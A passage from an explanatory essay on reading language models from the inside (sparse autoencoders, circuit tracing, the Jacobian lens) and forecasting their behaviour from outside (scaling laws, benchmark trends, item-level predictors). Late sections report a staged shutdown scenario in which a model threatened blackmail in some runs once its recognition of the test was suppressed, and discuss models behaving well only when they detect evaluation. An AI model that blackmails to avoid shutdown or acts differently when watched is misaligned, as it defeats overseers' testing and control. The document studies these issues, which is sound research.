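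The pentagon result comes from a tiny network. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) also calls it a hypothesis, but lists it among the main obstacles to interpreting these models.

Two findings support the superposition hypothesis, though neither is decisive. Researchers keep finding neurons with several meanings, and sparse autoencoders recover very large numbers of features, many of them much easier to interpret than single neurons. But in the example with features A and B, both units had two meanings even though the directions didn't overlap. According to Barez and colleagues, methods like sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

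Lecomte and colleagues found that neurons can acquire several meanings even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes this to noise in the neurons or to sparse regularisation, a training penalty that favours fewer active neurons. Roughly, a neuron's random initial weights may make it respond slightly more to two features than to others, and training then strengthens both responses. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes the result as a stable state that a network can settle into even when good performance doesn't require it.

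Why neurons have several meanings matters for building more readable models. If the network ran out of room, then giving each feature its own neuron requires a larger network or one that represents less. If neurons acquired several meanings by accident, a different training procedure might separate them with few drawbacks. Barez and colleagues attribute superposition to designs that leave training free to pack features together, and don't regard it as inevitable in either case. They describe attempts to restrict this packing, for example by limiting how many neurons can take part in processing an input. Their view weakens the claim that training itself makes models opaque, though the claim still applies to models built in the usual way.

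A model must also use the features it stores, and there is less evidence about how it does this. A network performs computation in superposition when it computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. *Spectral Superposition* reports theoretical results proving that this takes more resources than representing features alone. Braun and colleagues (2025) built a small network that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each function took one input and replaced it with zero if it was negative.

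*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) disputes that interpretation. A simple strategy, computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50, would give an average squared error of about 0.083. The network of Braun and colleagues did better than that when few inputs were active at once. But its design let the inputs mix, so training also rewarded it for reproducing a fixed mixture of them. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. When they took a network trained with the mixture and continued training it without the mixture, its error immediately rose to the level of the simple strategy. Up to a point, a stronger mixture also gave a lower error, which suggests that the advantage came from the mixture and not from the 100 functions.

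This removes one example but leaves the possibility open. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that superposition can help a network emulate circuits efficiently. Bhagat and colleagues' result also doesn't affect the pentagon, which concerns storage. They also report that they could not fully reverse-engineer the network, although it has only 50 neurons and they could inspect every weight.

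## The case that the computation can be read

Some researchers accept this evidence of opacity but attribute the opacity to a lack of tools. They argue that if a feature is a direction in activation space, a computer can search for that direction, and people can label it, follow it through the layers and change it. Changing it matters most because that tests the interpretation. A researcher who thinks a direction stands for "spider" can replace it with the direction for "ant" and check whether the model gives the answer for ants.

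### A dictionary for activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in which every entry is a direction. Its first layer computes a strength for each entry by multiplying the activation by a list of learned weights, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. Its second layer multiplies each entry by its strength and adds everything up:

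x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation, d_i is the direction of entry i, f_i is its strength and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts both layers to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many activations x:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using entries, weighted by λ. It includes the length of each direction, ‖d_i‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

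The penalty on entry strengths lets the method recover features that no single neuron represents. In the earlier two-unit example, feature A set both units to 0.707. A dictionary could describe that activation with two entries, one for each unit, each at a strength of 0.707, or with one entry of length 1 that points along A, at a strength of 1. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 1.414λ for the first and only λ for the second, so training favours the entry that matches the feature.

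In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead entries made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary and 65 per cent of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working entries.

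Some of these features were easy to label. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. In a random sample of features, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, so most features did not simply duplicate single neurons there.

Another feature was active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short program. It responded to the same mistake in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represented errors in code. They then forced it to a high value while the model read a correct program, and the model predicted an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the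 model predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault.

They also found a feature for addition. They gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and turned the addition feature up. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

### Tracing the causes of one answer

Features alone don't show how a model combined them to reach an answer. Researchers try to show this with circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with more readable ones and graphs the causes of a single output.

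Researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output using a few active features from a large dictionary. They then run one prompt through the original model and record the shares that each attention head gave to each position. With those shares held fixed, attention only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in their work on transformer circuits. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's activity times the strength of the link between them. The researchers draw the active features as points and the influences as arrows, and delete the weakest.

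Suppose, for the France prompt, a "Paris" feature in a late layer receives a total input of 5. In the graph, 2.5 of this might come from a "France" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.4 from many small influences. The remaining 0.6 would come from an unlabeled error, which is whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. If the error were 4, the graph would explain very little. Researchers check a promising graph by changing its features in the original model and watching the output.

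Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traced hidden multi-step reasoning, the planning of rhymes in poetry, and circuits that work across languages, according to *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer. The same research group also found that the model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the result, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) recall in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

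Each graph covers only one output on one prompt.

### Reading words from the middle of the model

The Jacobian lens is less detailed than a graph, but it works the same way on every prompt. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

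A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, each entry gives the amount by which one number in the final layer's residual stream would change if one number in an earlier layer's stream rose very slightly. The lens uses an average of such tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last steps:

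lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the table of learned token vectors that normally produces the logits.

Averaging separates what an activation generally means from its use on one prompt. Suppose activity in a direction makes "spider" more likely in almost any text but makes "eight" more likely only when the text asks about legs. The Jacobian for a prompt about legs contains both effects. When it is averaged over a thousand unrelated prompts, the effect on "eight" nearly disappears and the effect on "spider" remains.

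An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats a middle layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* compares it with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The model wrote only the answer, but 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers.

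### Swapping and suppressing concepts

A word in the list could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of an activation lay along each of two lens directions, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first on 54 per cent of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

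Exchanging the hidden concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than exchanging the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the concepts before it has computed the answer. If exchanging the concepts worked only by editing the answer, because the "spider" direction already contained a little of "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of each hidden concept without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all concepts. They split the result into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

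| Part exchanged | Share of the representation's variance | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | not applicable | 60% |
| Part that lens directions express | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens directions held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The small part accounted for most of the effect. The remainder also seems to act largely through lens directions in later layers, since its effect nearly vanished when the researchers held those directions fixed.

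In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Scores barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge tests, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. On translation, summarising and writing sonnets, they fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then carried results that the activations would otherwise have had to hold.

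A model can also use the same fact in two ways, only one of which depends on the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both cases, so a correct reading doesn't show that the model is using the representation the lens reads.

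Single examples can also make the method look more reliable than it is. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes swapping "France" for "China" and getting Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan as answers to four questions. Anthropic argues that the four answers could change together only if they all draw on one representation. In the full test, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers in another way or stores them in directions that don't match single words.

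The lens has a direction only for concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", the practice of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as two separate words that the researcher must put together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to detect them. Even in the middle layers, they can't make sense of some readings.

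### An outside check

Anthropic invited comments from neuroscientists, philosophers and an interpretability researcher before publication. Much of the commentary concerns consciousness, but some addresses how much the lens can explain. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors note that a model may contain many circuits that the shared directions never affect directly, in which case reading those directions would not explain the circuits.

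Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested the lens with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda reports that the core claims held up and that the method needed few prompts, since 10 worked almost as well as 1,000. Experiments on multilingual prompts and typing errors gave results similar to Anthropic's. Those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because his team made mistakes.

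On the questions with a hidden step, swapping the hidden concept changed Qwen's answers somewhat, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda offers an explanation that involves no intermediate step. The direction for "Paris" may be close to the sum of a direction for France and a direction for capital cities. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then work out "something French" and "a capital" separately and add them. Swapping "France" for "China" would still produce "Beijing", even though the model never identified the country and then looked up its capital.

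The hidden concept had the larger effect in Claude's middle layers, which counts against this explanation for Claude. Nanda thinks the explanation may be correct for Qwen, because his questions were too easy to require two steps. A successful exchange can therefore fit two accounts of the computation, and experimenters need further measurements at different depths to choose between them.

### Several dictionaries for one model

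Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. In the two-unit example, one entry was correct for the activation (0.707, 0.707) because we had assumed that the network had a feature A. Suppose the network instead has a "red" feature on the first unit and a "round" feature on the second, both active at 0.707. The activation is the same, so an autoencoder with a spare entry would still reduce its sparsity penalty by learning a single entry for "red and round", even if every later layer treats colour and shape separately. The objective rewards short descriptions of activations, and the shortest description may not match the parts that the model uses.

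Dictionary size also affects the result. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary grows. Neither dictionary is wrong, but a researcher will get different answers from each about how many concepts the model has or which one caused an output.

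Barez and colleagues also list as a failure of sparse autoencoders that their features change with the training seed. This seed sets the autoencoder's random starting weights and is unrelated to the seed used for sampling text. Two runs on identical activations can therefore produce different dictionaries of features. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may reflect that run's starting weights.

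All of these dictionaries also leave something out. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoder could fail to reconstruct as much as 35 per cent of the variance. The missing part may not be just noise, because in the results for the Jacobian lens, a part with only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance had most of the effect on the answer. Even a small remainder could matter as much to some other behaviour.

Researchers who favour reading models reply that interventions can settle many such disputes. If later layers process "red" and "round" separately, changing the first should affect what the model writes about colour but not about shape. Such a result is good evidence for the distinction, whichever dictionary it came from. But interventions can also push a model into states it never reaches on real text. Templeton and colleagues made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by setting that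 feature to ten times its highest normal value. This shows what the feature can do at that strength, but is weaker evidence of its role at ordinary strengths.

### Whether an explanation predicts new behaviour

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the prompt, found a feature and predicted what an edit would do. But someone deciding whether to trust a system needs to know what the unedited model will do on prompts nobody has tried.

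Feature labels imply predictions of this kind, which researchers can test on new inputs, as they did with the feature for code errors. A researcher who had seen it respond only to the misspelt variable might have labelled it "typing errors", but the tests showed that it doesn't respond to misspelt English. Templeton and colleagues could show that when such features were strongly active, the labelled concept was usually present. They had more difficulty measuring how often a feature responds when its concept is present. Forecasts need both measurements. An inactive "deception" feature, for example, is reassuring only if we know that it is rarely inactive while the model deceives.

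Gurnee and colleagues could partly predict where their method would work, since exchanges succeeded more often when the original concept's direction was already strongly active. But they cannot tell in advance whether a given task will depend on the lens directions. When they removed those directions, for instance, performance held up on multiple-choice knowledge questions but not on open trivia questions.

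One of their experiments used the theory to predict a change in behaviour. If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for speech, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in uninterrupted tasks. Its behaviour in those tasks improved, and the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" during them. Removing the directions for those words largely undid the improvement, though only partly on a test of deception. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label because the prediction could easily have failed.

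Internal readings can also cast doubt on a forecast based on outputs alone. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario where it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the scenario, and when the researchers suppressed directions of this kind, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. It may therefore have avoided blackmail partly because it recognised the test, and counting its replies could not have revealed this. Nanda expects the effect to be real but considers the experiment confounded, because suppressing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding words, which could itself change what it does next.

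His team found a possible example of a reading that generalises to new prompts. In Qwen, Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens after an ambiguous line of verse. The researchers then found that the same tokens appeared when the model read crossword clues, puns and gibberish, and much less often when it read Wikipedia articles. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise wordplay. In one altered run, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the nutritional value of eggs instead of noticing the pun. But removing the tokens' directions had little effect, and the researchers can't rule out that the stronger intervention just disrupted the model.

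A direct test of whether internal readings improve forecasts would give one group of forecasters a model's past outputs and another group the same outputs plus the readings, then ask both to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts. The swapping experiments show that researchers can find some of the causes of an answer, which should help with forecasting, but they don't make this comparison, so they don't measure how much it helps.

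### Models built to be readable, and how much understanding is enough

Another way to address rival explanations is to train models that allow fewer of them. Barez and colleagues group these methods by whether training restricts the number of active features, the number of non-zero weights or the links in attention. In a layer the size of GPT-3's, a neuron normally takes input from all 12,288 numbers in the residual stream. If training allowed only one weight in a thousand to differ from zero, the neuron would have about 12 inputs, and a person could examine each of them. Accidental links between overlapping features would also be easier to find.

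A network with far fewer connections can presumably compute less unless it is made larger. An explanation of a sparse model also applies only to that model. It would help explain an existing commercial system only if researchers could show that both models use the same method.

Researchers who agree on all this still disagree about the goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism, from pragmatic interpretability, which judges a method by whether it helps with a particular safety task. Greenspan and colleagues pursue the ambitious kind. They accept that any readable account must leave out fine detail, but want mathematical limits on how much that detail could affect the output. They look to renormalisation for these limits, a set of techniques physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale while keeping track of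 what the fine scale contributes. Their paper sets out a research programme and doesn't yet provide such limits for a large language model.

Nanda judges the Jacobian lens by how useful it is in practice. He expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives, and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He still thinks it is worth building for Google's own models because it can suggest explanations for researchers to check by other means. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model had received fabricated search results designed to manipulate it, and the lens showed "injection" and "fake". Nanda writes that when he first read the example, he would not have thought of the explanation these words suggest.

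A researcher investigating a strange output can use an incomplete tool, because one good lead may be enough and a false one only wastes time. But a company that wants to rule out a behaviour needs to know that the tool would have detected it. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is this reliable. They warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that the model carries it out without using the lens directions, just as it continues a passage in Spanish without them.

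## The case that behaviour can be forecast without looking inside

Tracing the causes of a single answer takes a lot of work, and it is still unclear how much this helps predict what a model will do next. Some researchers therefore study only behaviour. They record what models do, look for patterns and use them to predict new cases, much as an insurer sets a premium without knowing why any particular driver will crash.

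Weather forecasting, another common comparison, fits less well because modern forecasters solve equations that describe how the atmosphere works. To make a forecast, an insurer needs only a large record of past cases and some reason to believe that next year's drivers will resemble last year's. Researchers can meet these two conditions fairly easily for some properties of language models and barely at all for others.

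### Average error

The easiest thing to forecast is the loss, the penalty that training reduces, averaged over text the model hasn't seen. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this average falls along a smooth curve as the model, the training data and the amount of computation grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a widely used formula for the curve in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

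Here L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little training text. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

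Suppose α is 0.3 and the second term is 0.4 for a model with 1 billion weights. Increasing the weights tenfold divides that term by 10^0.3, or about 2, so it falls to 0.2 at 10 billion weights and 0.1 at 100 billion. Each tenfold increase brings half the improvement of the one before. A company can fit the constants on small, cheap models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

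These "scaling laws" are patterns in measurements, and nobody has proved that they continue beyond the models already measured. The constants depend on the text and on how engineers build and train the models. The formula predicts only an average, not whether the model can do long division or how it will behave after post-training.

A company also can't use the formula to work out whether a larger model is worth its cost. Earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article on the news site Transformer, describes how that pattern ended. GPT-4.5, a big model OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many observers, and GPT-5 used less computation in its initial training than GPT-4.5. People who think scaling will resume blame a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve a model,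 neither of which would mean that the formula's predictions were wrong.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of several of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that these models gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that such abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

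He nevertheless wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on the loss, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. This is a reasonable use of the forecast, because a warning that something new is coming can justify precautions even if nobody can say what it is.

A model can also improve without its loss falling. Pachocki concedes that a chain of thought doesn't lower the loss, although it greatly improves what a model can do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A forecast based on the loss alone would have been that GPT-5.2 would be about as capable as GPT-4.

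### Overall capability

The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI does reflect that progress. It combines results from a few dozen benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. GPT-4 scores 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, GPT-5 150 and GPT-5.2 153. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

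Epoch's figures let us check how well extrapolation would have worked. Each forecast in the table extends a straight line through the scores of two leading models.

| Line through | Date of forecast | Forecast | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | December 2024 | 128.5 | 142.7 (o1) |
| o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | June 2026 | 162.4 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

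The June 2026 forecast is almost exactly right, which is partly luck, since Epoch's margin of error for Claude Fable 5 is about 3 points either way. The December 2024 forecast is 14 points too low, which equals a whole year's progress at the later rate. That date is a harsh test, because GPT-4 had been such a large advance that the best score hardly moved in the following year. But a longer record would also have misled forecasters, because nothing in the earlier scores signalled that progress would speed up. Epoch AI finds that the rate of progress rose by 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

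Experts who forecast by judgement have often been too cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 has since scored 33 per cent on one version of the test.

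That version has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 points. According to a reader's comment below the institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of them had solved. The result is therefore less surprising than the scores suggest, though the institute had also found that experts were too cautious on three older benchmarks.

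Other forecasters did better. In Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025, the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Epoch suggests that the Cybench forecast was too low partly because people expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. An error of this kind is stronger evidence against intuition than against extrapolation. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in 2025 were also about right on benchmarks, although they underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue.

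### Single skills

A single benchmark score is harder to forecast than an index, because it can stay near zero through several generations of models and then climb quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. In the same year, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described how loss falls predictably while particular skills appear abruptly.

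In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), jumps appear with measures such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The probability of the correct tokens rises smoothly over the same range of models.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, every token must be right, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

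| Per-token accuracy | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

On a test of 100 such questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would probably get none right and appear to lack the skill. As per-token accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 11 to 60 per cent, although nothing in the model has changed suddenly. A researcher who had recorded per-token accuracy from the start would have expected the improvement.

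Single skills are still not easy to forecast. If someone expects a per-token accuracy of 0.9 and the next model reaches 0.95, the forecast is off by 5 points for tokens but by 25 points for whole answers. Users mostly need whole answers, since an order number with one wrong digit matches the wrong order or none. The forecaster also has to know in advance which skill to measure, and smooth curves for familiar skills don't help predict the abilities that Pachocki expects but can't name.

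Some researchers also deny that scoring explains every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve, at a given level of difficulty, unless it has a minimum number of layers. Its author considers this a very strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result shows that a real threshold can exist, but not that such thresholds cause the reported jumps in large models. Someone who has worked out what computation the task requires can predict the threshold, but only by using the knowledge of mechanisms that forecasting from outside is meant to avoid.

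*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, finds that smoother measures remove some jumps and leave others. Models that differ only in their random training seed can fall into two groups, one with a skill and one without, even though the average over many models rises gradually. A forecaster might then be able to estimate what share of training runs will produce the skill, but a company that can afford only one run would still not know whether its model will have it.

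### Single answers

An average score is little help to someone who is about to rely on a model's answer to a particular question. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but that figure gives the same estimate for the easiest problem as for the hardest.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate questions and models separately on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and an understanding of other people's beliefs. Each rubric runs from 0 to "5 or more". One covers volume, because ten easy additions marked as a single item are hard to get entirely right. Each addition is another chance to make a mistake, as is each token in a sequence of ten. A language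 model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

The researchers ran 15 models on these questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. In one of their illustrations, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2. This comparison gives the user a reason for the forecast, although it doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

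For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict the probability of success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that work directly from the text of the question. One was a random forest that used averaged word vectors, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion weights that they trained further for this purpose.

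The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Tasks used in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
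| Llama, trained further | 0.84 | 0.79 | sharp drop |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | sharp drop |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the Llama predictor, but they need far less computation. Training them took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama predictor. The ratings are more accurate when the questions are new. Even so, on new benchmarks the predictor ranks one pair in four the wrong way round. AUROC fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others.

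Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the decline to gaps in their data, which had few very difficult questions and left many combinations of demands uncovered. They expect better coverage to restore the lost accuracy, but that is a hypothesis. The strongest model they tested, o1, is also about 20 points below the best model of June 2026 on Epoch's index. (These figures come from the preprint. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that *Nature* has since published the paper.)

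The ratings-based predictor is also well calibrated, so when it gives a probability of 80 per cent, the model succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 answered 84 per cent of all the questions correctly, so a predictor that gave 84 per cent every time would be well calibrated on them but have an AUROC of only 0.5. A company could use that predictor to estimate how many wrong answers to expect, but a user couldn't use it to tell which answers to distrust. A predictor that separates likely successes from likely failures lets the company send the doubtful questions to another model or to a person.

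### People and models as forecasters

Most users don't have a trained predictor, so they try a model on some questions and guess from the results where else it will succeed. This works reasonably well with people, since someone who can solve university mathematics problems can nearly always do basic arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues point out that a language model may solve the university problems but struggle with some basic arithmetic.

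Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan found in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) that people generalise from a model's successes and failures in consistent ways, but that models don't always perform as people expect. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because its good answers to some questions lead them to trust it on too many others.

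A model might forecast its own behaviour better than outsiders can if it had access to information that records of its behaviour don't contain. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did on simple tasks, but the researchers could not get the same result on more complex ones. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) looked for a similar advantage in what open models report about grammar and word prediction, and found no evidence of it.

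Even a model that predicts its own answers well may not accurately explain how it produces them, as Claude's inaccurate account of how it had added two numbers suggests. This doesn't matter for forecasting as long as the predictions remain accurate. But someone has to check them against the model's actual behaviour, and those checks have the same limits as any other record of behaviour.

### What a forecast of success leaves out

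Item-level predictors forecast whether an answer will be correct, a small part of what there is to know about it. If a reply has 200 tokens with an average entropy of half a bit each, its text has 100 bits of uncertainty, as much as 100 tosses of a fair coin. Knowing whether the reply will be correct removes at most one of those bits.

Forecasting only whether a model will succeed may be enough for a factual question, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally good, but it leaves out a great deal when an answer can go wrong in several ways. A customer-support system that makes a mistake might ask an unnecessary question or refund the wrong customer. Estimating the risk requires knowing both how often the system fails and how serious the failures are, and a forecast of success gives only the frequency.

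Many requests, such as those for advice or for help with something harmful, also have no single correct answer. To forecast how a model will respond to them, researchers need records of its behaviour in similar situations. These records contain few examples of rare outputs, and a small change in wording can make a new situation less similar to the recorded ones than it looks.

The records must also resemble real use, and test records may not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have recognised Anthropic's blackmail scenario as an evaluation, and Pachocki expects models to get better at this. If a model behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, more evaluations of the same kind will make forecasters more confident without making their forecasts more accurate.

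## The case that varying answers are an engineering fault

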